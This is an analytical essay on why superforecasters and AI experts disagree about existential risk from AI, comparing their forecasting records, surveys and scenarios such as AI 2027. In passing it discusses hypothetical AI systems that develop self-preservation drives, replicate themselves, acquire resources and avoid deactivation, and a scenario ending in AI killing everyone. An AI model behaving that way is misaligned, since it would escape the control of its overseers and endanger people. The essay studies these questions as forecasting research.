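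*The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Tetlock and colleagues, points out that the hedge funds with the best track records were the most vulnerable to rare, extreme events in 2008. The comparison is a useful warning, but it exaggerates the problem for forecasters. Ignoring rare disasters can make a fund a lot of money until one happens, but it barely improves a forecaster's Brier score.

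Because of the scoring problem, tournaments haven't tested superforecasters on very small probabilities, but that doesn't show that their estimates of AI risk are too low. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events, so the figures from the 2022 tournament could be too high or too low. If the real chance of extinction from AI is 0.4%, the superforecasters were right, even though their record couldn't have shown it.

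If this lack of testing explained the whole disagreement, the concerned and skeptical groups should mostly agree about outcomes that neither considers rare or that would be easy to score. In 2023 they did agree that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. But the concerned group gave a 43% chance of a year with economic growth above 15% by 2070, and the skeptical group gave 2%. One of those forecasts would get a much worse Brier score than the other, so the score's insensitivity to tiny probabilities can't explain a gap that large.

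### How have superforecasters done on big surprises?

On February 20, 2020, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later, which it did. Two weeks later, they still saw no reason to revise the forecast, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. This counts against the claim that superforecasters excel at revising their views.

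Scott Alexander defended the forecasters who missed the pandemic in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020). He noted that the stock market had reached a record high on February 12, so investors hadn't seen the pandemic coming either. He also mentioned that forecasters had given Brexit a 23% chance just before the British voted for it, and argued that the best forecasters were probably doing about as well as anyone could with the information they had. I find this only partly convincing, because the fact that many investors made the same mistake doesn't show that it was unavoidable.

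However, people remember these two misses because the events happened, so the misses don't show that superforecasters expect too little change. A fair test would check whether roughly 3 in 100 of all the events they forecast at about 3% occurred.

Tetlock thought that experts had been good at warning about the basic danger of a pandemic, but might be worse at adapting once it was under way. Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19* says that superforecasters often predicted the coronavirus more accurately than scientists did. This difference makes sense if tournaments reward people for following the news closely. It suggests that superforecasters could be more useful for predicting the course of an AI crisis than whether one will happen. But experts who warned about pandemics could point to many earlier ones, and there has been no earlier AI takeover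 to point to.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also surprised many people who followed politics for a living. But Samotsvety, a forecasting team that includes some superforecasters, says in *Team achievements* that it foresaw the invasion and bet on it. Because the team chose which achievements to list, this shows that some very good forecasters can anticipate a major break from the past, but not that superforecasters usually do.

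After the invasion began, forecasters on public websites made the opposite mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* collected estimates from 54% to 69% that Russia would control Kyiv by early April. One site's estimate had fallen to 14% by March 14, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) shows that it fell to 2% a week later. These crowds were open to anyone, unlike groups of superforecasters, but their estimates show that people who enjoy forecasting can overestimate change and then correct themselves quickly.

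Forecasting as far ahead as 2100 is much harder. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead, but in Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell toward chance by five years out. He wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the "excruciatingly obvious." *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a later tournament whose 398 questions lasted 87 days on average and eight months at most. The period from 2022 to 2100 is more than 300 times that average.

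Newer tests don't yet show how accurate superforecasters are on long-range questions. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, but its longer-range questions haven't been resolved yet, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The AI experts don't have a tested record on questions about 2100 either, so the superforecasters' lack of one is no reason to prefer the experts' estimates.

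### Who becomes an expert on AI risk?

Suppose 1,000 computer science students read the argument for AI risk, and 100 of them find it convincing. If 20% of those 100 go into AI safety, but only 2% of the other 900 do, the field gains 20 people who accept the argument and 18 who don't. A survey of the field would then find that a majority accept the argument, although 90% of the students were unconvinced. This majority would result from who entered the field rather than from anything they learned on the job.

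Researchers can make the imbalance worse by recruiting through effective altruist networks and existential risk organizations, as the 2022 and 2023 studies partly did. Those are sensible places to find people who know the argument well, but people who accept it are also most likely to be there.

This is a good reason not to treat the experts' median as an independent verdict, but it isn't a reason to think they are wrong. Many people who study volcanoes presumably chose the work because they correctly thought volcanoes were dangerous. The 100 convinced students might also have been the best judges in the class. Concern also isn't limited to people who work on safety. Field cites a survey of thousands of authors from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI.

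If self-selection explains the experts' concern, people who study the argument because it's on a reading list should end up much less worried than people who sought it out, even if both groups trust arguments equally. The skeptics in the 2023 study come closest to the first group, but the organizers chose them because they were skeptical, so we can't tell how people with no prior view would have reacted.

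### Does knowing the argument make people worry?

Another explanation, from Field's survey, is that many skeptics don't know enough about AI safety to be concerned. About 66% of respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

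People who knew more about AI safety research were less likely to see AI as a tool. For example, Field asked about scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

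The relationship is fairly weak, however. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The few safety researchers, most of whom came from the AI safety fellowship where Field did the research, could account for much of the correlation. Their average agreement was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the term than everyone else, these two differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18. Familiarity could then be unrelated to concern among the other respondents.

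People can also accept a premise without knowing the research behind it. Just over half of respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many who leaned toward the tool view must have thought these risks deserved some attention.

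If unfamiliarity causes skepticism, learning the argument should make people more concerned, whether or not they usually trust arguments. The evidence is mixed. The short passages that Field assigned had no statistically significant effect, but a few minutes of reading can't make anyone an expert. At the Harvard event, people who knew little about AI risk raised their estimates the most. The skeptics in 2023 are stronger evidence against this explanation, because they learned a lot about the argument and still rejected it. Karger said he saw no evidence that they would have agreed with the concerned group after 1,000 hours, but nobody has tried that, so there is no evidence either way.

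Some of Field's respondents did object to the reasoning itself. One complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered drama instead of evidence. Field compares his results to the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts with problems in past or existing systems, and a philosophy approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. The more concerned respondents knew more safety theory and slightly less about practical machine learning, as you would expect if they preferred the philosophy approach. The survey can't show whether they became worried because they knew the theory or learned it because they already liked that way of thinking.

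### Do the two sides use different kinds of premises?

Perhaps the two sides reason in similar ways but believe different things about AI. *Why They Disagree* examined where their arguments diverge, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The researchers used language models to extract the chain of premises behind each guest's conclusions, including unstated ones. Human reviewers checked 200 of the chains and had no reservations about 196.

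The corpus included 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. The models compared each pessimistic argument with each optimistic one by a different speaker and found that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. They then identified the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled any other disagreement first. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments and how often it was at the root of a disagreement.

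| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will be true) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is desirable) | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The speakers rarely disagreed about values, and they disagreed about facts much less than you might expect given how often they brought facts up. They mainly disagreed about whether AI is designed and controllable by its makers, or whether its abilities and failures emerge in ways its makers can't foresee. Field's two clusters differ in much the same way.

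After the researchers accounted for topic, pessimists and optimists used a similar mix of causal and factual premises. If pessimists relied on theory and optimists on experience, the pessimists should have used more causal premises and the optimists more factual ones. The pessimists' arguments were slightly longer, with an average of 5.85 premises compared with 5.47. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both made arguments that depend partly on a record of past cases. LeCun argued that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy compared permanently safe AI to software that stays free of bugs for a century, and the models inferred the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software bug-free indefinitely.

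The study could still have missed a difference in style, because its factual category doesn't separate base rates from other facts. Guests who agree to discuss AI for hours on a podcast probably also like arguments more than most people do.

The contrast between precedent and theory was clearer when guests discussed jobs. Optimists pointed out that new jobs had replaced old ones in the past, while pessimists argued that this wouldn't happen again because AI can do intellectual work too. If a general reasoning style explained these views, guests who rejected the precedent for jobs should also be more willing to accept a theoretical case for extinction. Researchers could check this with guests who discussed both jobs and extinction.

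If specific premises explain the disagreement about extinction, people who come to accept the same premises should come to agree on the risk, even if they trust arguments about other subjects no more or less than before. They should still disagree about the risk if reasoning style explains it. The superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's argument can't show which explanation is right, because the superforecasters accepted his early premises but not his later ones about whether people could contain the damage.

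## Who has forecast AI progress more accurately?

Forecasts of human extinction are hard to check, but many forecasts of how quickly AI would improve can now be compared with what happened. The results can show whether the superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, understood the technology better or worse than the experts who put it at 3%. They can also show whether people who rely on arguments about AI anticipated its progress.

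### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 short-run questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had answers. On AI, the biggest surprises came from three tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The tests were MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages of text. At the Olympiad, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

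| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Language models got better at many things at once, so anyone who underestimated them made much the same mistake on all four. Treating the results as one surprise favors the experts' forecasts by roughly 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the outcomes were independent.

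The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this brought their forecasts closer to the outcome only in AI.

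The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the groups of participants across all resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other that the current trend would continue. The questions suited both rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule.

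### Do accurate forecasters think the risk is low?

The institute also found that the correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the argument that we should accept the low estimates because the best forecasters gave them. It does less to weaken the opposite argument, that people who foresaw AI progress are right to worry, because the accuracy scores also covered subjects other than AI, such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons.

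A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a real relationship. With 169 people, chance could move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which pulls the correlation toward zero. Suppose skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores, and the true correlation between skill and low risk estimates is 0.30. The correlation between scores and low risk estimates would then be 0.30 × √0.30, or about 0.16, which could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

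The questions also tested the wrong part of the argument. When superforecasters assessed Carlsmith's premises, they thought powerful AI was likely and mainly doubted that people would fail to contain it. Predicting the Olympiad result accurately doesn't show that someone can predict whether governments would respond to a dangerous system in time.

### Status quo, trend or argument

People can forecast AI progress by assuming that things will stay as they are, by extending a measured trend, or by working out what causes progress and whether those causes will continue. These methods can give very different answers. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a system can complete at a chosen success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. In April 2026, the longest tasks that systems could complete at an 80% success rate would take a skilled person 1.5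 hours.

A status-quo forecast for the end of 2026 would therefore be 1.5 hours. If the figure doubled every seven months, it would reach about three and a half hours. If it doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead), it would reach nearly six and a half. A causal argument could support a forecast higher or lower than any of these. Progress might speed up if AI systems were helping to build their successors, or slow down if companies were running short of computing power.

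Trend extrapolation is closer to using a base rate than to following an argument, because it predicts from past results without a theory of what produced them. Tetlock and Mellers nevertheless counted it as part of the inside view. A superforecaster who underestimated AI progress could often have done better by extending past trends. Her mistake doesn't show that she should have trusted an argument about instrumental convergence, or even one about AI progress.

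Choosing which trend to extend usually requires an argument. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) describes getting this wrong. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to its earlier rate, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

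Todd's main claim proved more accurate than his numbers. He argued that four sources of progress, including larger training runs and giving systems more computing time per problem, would all continue through 2028. He used this causal argument to predict that the trend would continue, but someone could have made much the same forecast just by extending the recent graph.

### People who forecast from arguments

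In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed whether an AI system would win gold at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, gave it 8%, and gave 4% to a system solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky, who distrusted smooth trends, put gold at 16% or more. AI systems won gold in July 2025, but *hurtling through 2026* reports that they all failed on problem 6, usually the hardest. A year later, several systems got a perfect score.

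Yudkowsky had given the gold medal at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had considered them equally good forecasters should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is a small change. Both thought that gold was unlikely. Both were also worried about AI, so the bet can't show whether worried people forecast better than unworried ones. Yudkowsky didn't derive his figure from a theory of AI. He offered it as a rough minimum and said he would need to look into the question before saying more.

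Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, is a more impressive success. He wrote a story of the next five years, working out each year from the one before. More than a year before ChatGPT, he anticipated AI systems that reason step by step, American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. But he also predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into rival ideological territories by 2026, which hasn't happened on anything like that scale. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a system built by Meta had already finished in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022.

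Yudkowsky's older predictions were much worse. Ben Garfinkel collected several in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity. In 2001, he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also criticized him for being confident, in a 2008 debate with Hanson, that a small project could suddenly take the lead with a few insights and little computing power. Since then, companies have made much of their progress by spending enormous sums on computing power.

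Yudkowsky has long since disowned his earliest views, and few people would want to be judged by what they wrote at 20. Still, the nanotechnology prediction matters here because, like his later warning about AI, it was a theoretical argument that a new technology would kill everyone by default. One failure doesn't refute the later argument, but anyone who counts Yudkowsky's successes in favor of his method should count this failure against it.

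Garfinkel was a critic looking for failures. Admirers look for successes, which can be just as misleading. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted in 2025 that AI would soon solve many open problems in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy." Schmidt may have understood something that others missed, or he may have been lucky. If 1,000 people each make a bold prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will be right, and people will remember those ten. A fair comparison requires recording forecasts in advance and scoring all of them.

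### Contests and surveys

Steinhardt commissioned some of the first forecasts of this kind in 2021, from the company Hypermind. Its forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7% on MATH in June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%, about what they expected for 2025. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Extending a trend wouldn't have helped much with MATH, because the test was only months old and the best systems had scored about 7%.

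A later survey comes closer to testing the forecasts of people who worry about AI. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines, like human extinction, above 10%. The table compares the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened, using figures from the research group Epoch AI.

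| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

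The forecasters were very close on two of the tests, too low on two and too high on one. They predicted about half the actual revenue. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

These forecasts look much better than those from the 2022 tournament, but the AI Digest forecasters had the advantage of looking only one year ahead and already knowing about o3, an OpenAI model that had raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. A fairer comparison is within the AI Digest group. People who expected the all-capable machines by 2030 forecast the five tests slightly less accurately than people who expected them later, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

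Plausible arguments can lead to bad forecasts. Some forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because these would suggest that their systems were dangerously good at hacking. This argument helped push the forecast 20 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters argued that the tasks suited the newest models and that companies were working hard to improve their scores. Epoch AI's analyst still thought these arguments were broadly right and couldn't explain why scores hadn't risen further. OpenAI later audited the problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Those faults may have held scores down even if the forecasters judged the models correctly.

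Biosecurity experts and superforecasters made a more worrying error in a study that the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. Most expected an AI system to match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work around 2030 or later, but tests in April 2025 suggested that one already had. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI had that ability, so misjudging AI progress also led these experts to underestimate the risk fivefold.

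### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the institute began a larger project of monthly surveys that will run for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe surveying 339 experts in computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Participants earn more for accurate forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

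The panel's members forecast both near and distant events, so their answers should eventually show whether those who were right about 2026 hold different views about 2040. The experts and superforecasters have mostly agreed so far, but when they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

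The table compares several forecasts, from the panel and from Todd's account, with the latest results. Todd is a member of the panel.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
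| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% in September 2026 |

Nearly all the misses are in the same direction, but some are less bad than they look. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, reaching the level experts had expected for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* then said that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI. A commenter pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 14% would be about two. The models before it had each solved at most one, though between them they had solved three. FrontierMath's makers also corrected many faulty problems in June 2026, which may explain part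 of the jump in scores.

The METR forecast is harder to excuse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and that experts, superforecasters and the public all gave medians between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR published the result of 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed. To get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, the figure would have had to double about every seven months, much slower than the pace Kokotajlo and his colleagues had measured. Todd forecast six hours, and in October he thought his forecast was on track.

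The superforecasters gave the earliest median date, 2028, for a system that succeeds at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037.

Expertise doesn't protect people from large errors either. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most important in mathematics. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof, and doing so could take years. Even so, Todd says he was woefully wrong to give such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

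People who expected the wider world to change slowly have done better. Most forecasters, including Todd, thought that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and they were right. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that even impressive inventions take a long time to change how people work. But it is early to judge, and the revenue figures show that people started paying for AI much sooner than almost anyone expected.

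Some of the panel's longer-range results need careful interpretation. The institute described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked participants what share of the panel would choose each as the best match. The original report said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose it. Such a prediction isn't a probability that the scenario will happen. A participant should answer 30% whether they are certain that 30% of the panel will choose the scenario or only think that 30% is the most likely share. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025, after critics pointed out the mistake. Critics had also complained that even the slow scenario included robots that could load a dishwasher, which left no separate option for people who expected less progress.

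People have also forecast when AI would match the superforecasters themselves. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, report that Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. By July 2026, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though this doesn't prove that they were equally accurate. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It says that AI hasn't equaled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, but admits that this sample is small. So far, Cowen's forecast looks much closer than Silver's, and the period he gave hasn't ended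 yet.

### How accurate was AI 2027?

The best-known recent forecast based on argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research, which speeds up progress enough for them to build superintelligent systems before the end of 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills everyone.

In early 2026, the forecasters found that progress on the things they could measure had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. At that pace, a step that takes a year in the scenario actually takes about 18 months. A later comparison gave about 75%, and by August 2026 their estimate was 70% to 90%. The forecasters were grading their own work, but Todd also considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It even underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn.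 It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

The scenario was also faster than its authors' overall forecasts. Kokotajlo said in a post on X that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the story, and that the group had expected things to take longer than 2027 even when it published, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The year 2027 was the modal forecast, the single most likely year. A forecaster can consider one year the most likely and still think a later date is more probable overall. If she gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 15%, most of her probability may lie in later years.

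So far, most of this could be a success for extrapolation, since a fast trend continued. Unlike a simple extrapolation, the scenario also claims that AI will speed up AI research, and its authors have looked for ways to measure this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizons are a weak guide, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds programmers up and how quickly that gain doubles. For instance, if AI makes programmers 1.4 times as fast, the gain is 0.4, and doubling it would make them 1.8 times as fast.

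In the fall of 2026, METR made the first outside estimate of the speedup from AI. It judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts the speedup five months ahead of their scenario. If METR is right, Lifland and colleagues used a causal argument to predict an acceleration that a simple extension of earlier trends would have missed.

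METR is very uncertain about its estimate, however, and wouldn't be surprised by an overall speedup anywhere between 1.3x and 3x. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its own contribution would be a speedup of about 1.2x to 2.4x. Lifland and colleagues also wrote their analysis quickly and warned that it might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

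Many people shortened their forecasts after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thought much of this change was overdue, because the AI companies had already been describing the same acceleration. He also worried that some people were now overreacting. The team behind the scenario had a detailed theory of how AI would develop, but it had still moved its forecasts later at the end of 2025 and earlier again in 2026, mostly in response to new measurements.

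## Have capable AI systems brought the estimates closer together?

The unmoved reader said he would wait for something he could observe, and by 2026 there was plenty. If skeptics distrust theory but accept demonstrations, dangerous behavior by real AI systems should change their estimates more than eight weeks of argument did in 2023. A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thought some machine learning researchers doubted that abstract argument could support strong conclusions without more directly relevant data.

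### Why react to something you expected?

People can also react late to an argument they have already accepted. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith says he took the case for AI risk seriously for years without feeling worried. He expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the models that followed ChatGPT. He says this was because his gut had failed to use information his head already had.

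He illustrates the mistake with an imagined future model. Someone is 80% sure that the model will be frighteningly intelligent. If she met such a model, she would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise she would put it at 10%. Her estimate today should therefore be:

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

But before the model arrives, she imagines that seeing it would raise her estimate only to 20%, so she says 18%. When it arrives, her estimate jumps to 50%, even though the model is what she expected.

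Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in his own report. He had given a 65% chance that powerful AI agents would be feasible by 2070 and a 5% chance of catastrophe, which implied a risk of only about 8% if such agents existed. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more worried than that.

A consistent forecaster's current estimate is the average of the estimates she might hold later, so she can give at most a 1 in *x* chance to her estimate ever rising *x*-fold. A skeptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%. The same rule applies to a pessimist's estimate of survival, so someone who is 99.99% sure of doom can give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

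She can still sometimes predict the direction of the change. In an example Carlsmith borrows from the researcher Katja Grace, you are drifting down a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is 8% now, but you should expect it to rise to 10% when you pass the first mile and see no sign. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe can similarly expect to become a little more worried before becoming less worried.

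In 2023, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, learning only that it will arrive by 2100 should raise the chance of catastrophe to about 0.13%. An unexpectedly early arrival could justify a larger increase. But if a skeptic jumped to 10%, either they learned something surprising about the danger itself or their earlier estimate didn't reflect what they believed.

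A person who becomes worried only after seeing a system may have distrusted the argument, or may have accepted it without feeling its force, and it is hard to tell afterward which happened. The later reaction isn't always more accurate. Carlsmith points out that someone with a phobia of flying will overestimate the chance of a crash once she is on the plane, and shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. On AI, though, he generally trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more evidence by then.

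### Points or odds?

Whether the camps came closer during the 2023 study depends on how you measure the distance between them. One measure is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 25% gives odds of 1 to 3, and 0.10% gives odds of 1 to 999. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 333.

| | Start | End | Reduction in gap |
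|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% | |
| Skeptical median | 0.10% | 0.12% | |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Odds ratio | 333 | 208 | 38% |

The concerned group accounted for almost all of the change in percentage points. The two groups' changes were more similar in odds, with the concerned group's falling by a quarter and the skeptics' rising by a fifth. But Rosenberg and colleagues also report averages, and the skeptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error, so it is hard to say that the skeptics as a group became more worried.

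Percentage points are more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, since the expected loss is proportional to the probability, but odds are more useful for judging how people respond to evidence. Suppose a demonstration is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as it is if AI won't. By Bayes' rule, everyone's odds of a catastrophe should rise tenfold. The skeptic goes from 0.10% to about 1%, and the concerned person from 25% to about 77%. The gap in points triples, but the odds ratio is still 333 because both people responded identically.

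If skeptics are waiting for something observable, a demonstration should raise their odds by a larger factor than it raises the odds of people who had already accepted the argument.

### The dangerous-capabilities question

The participants in 2023 said in advance how they would react to one such demonstration. The question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation in the wild. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, no other question about events by 2030 was expected to reduce their disagreement more.

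The table shows the medians. The median skeptic gave a yes answer a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

| | Concerned | Skeptical | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe at the start | 25% | 0.10% | 24.9 | 333 |
| Forecast if the answer is yes | 25% | 1.0% | 24.0 | 33 |
| Forecast if the answer is no | 22.8% | 0.10% | 22.7 | 295 |

If an evaluator found all three abilities, the skeptics' odds would rise about tenfold and the concerned group's would not change. This is therefore some of the best evidence that skeptics respond to demonstrations, and Rosenberg and colleagues read it that way too. But the skeptics would still be 24 points below the concerned group.

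The concerned median stayed at 25% partly because members of the group disagreed about what a yes would mean. Xander added ten points because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner. Zoe became a little less worried because evaluators would have been able to catch the problem, and Riley couldn't tell which effect was larger. The group would also have been slightly less worried if the abilities hadn't appeared by 2030. Its members would therefore accept evidence that AI was safe, unlike a worrier Carlsmith overheard in 2018, who would accept only evidence that it was dangerous.

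The researchers asked about the possibility of at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields showing instrumental convergence. Knowing whether such examples would appear made no difference to the median member of either group. Ume, who was concerned, thought they would be easy to produce. Gus, a skeptic, had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one, and thought more examples would only make people less willing to let AI act on its own.

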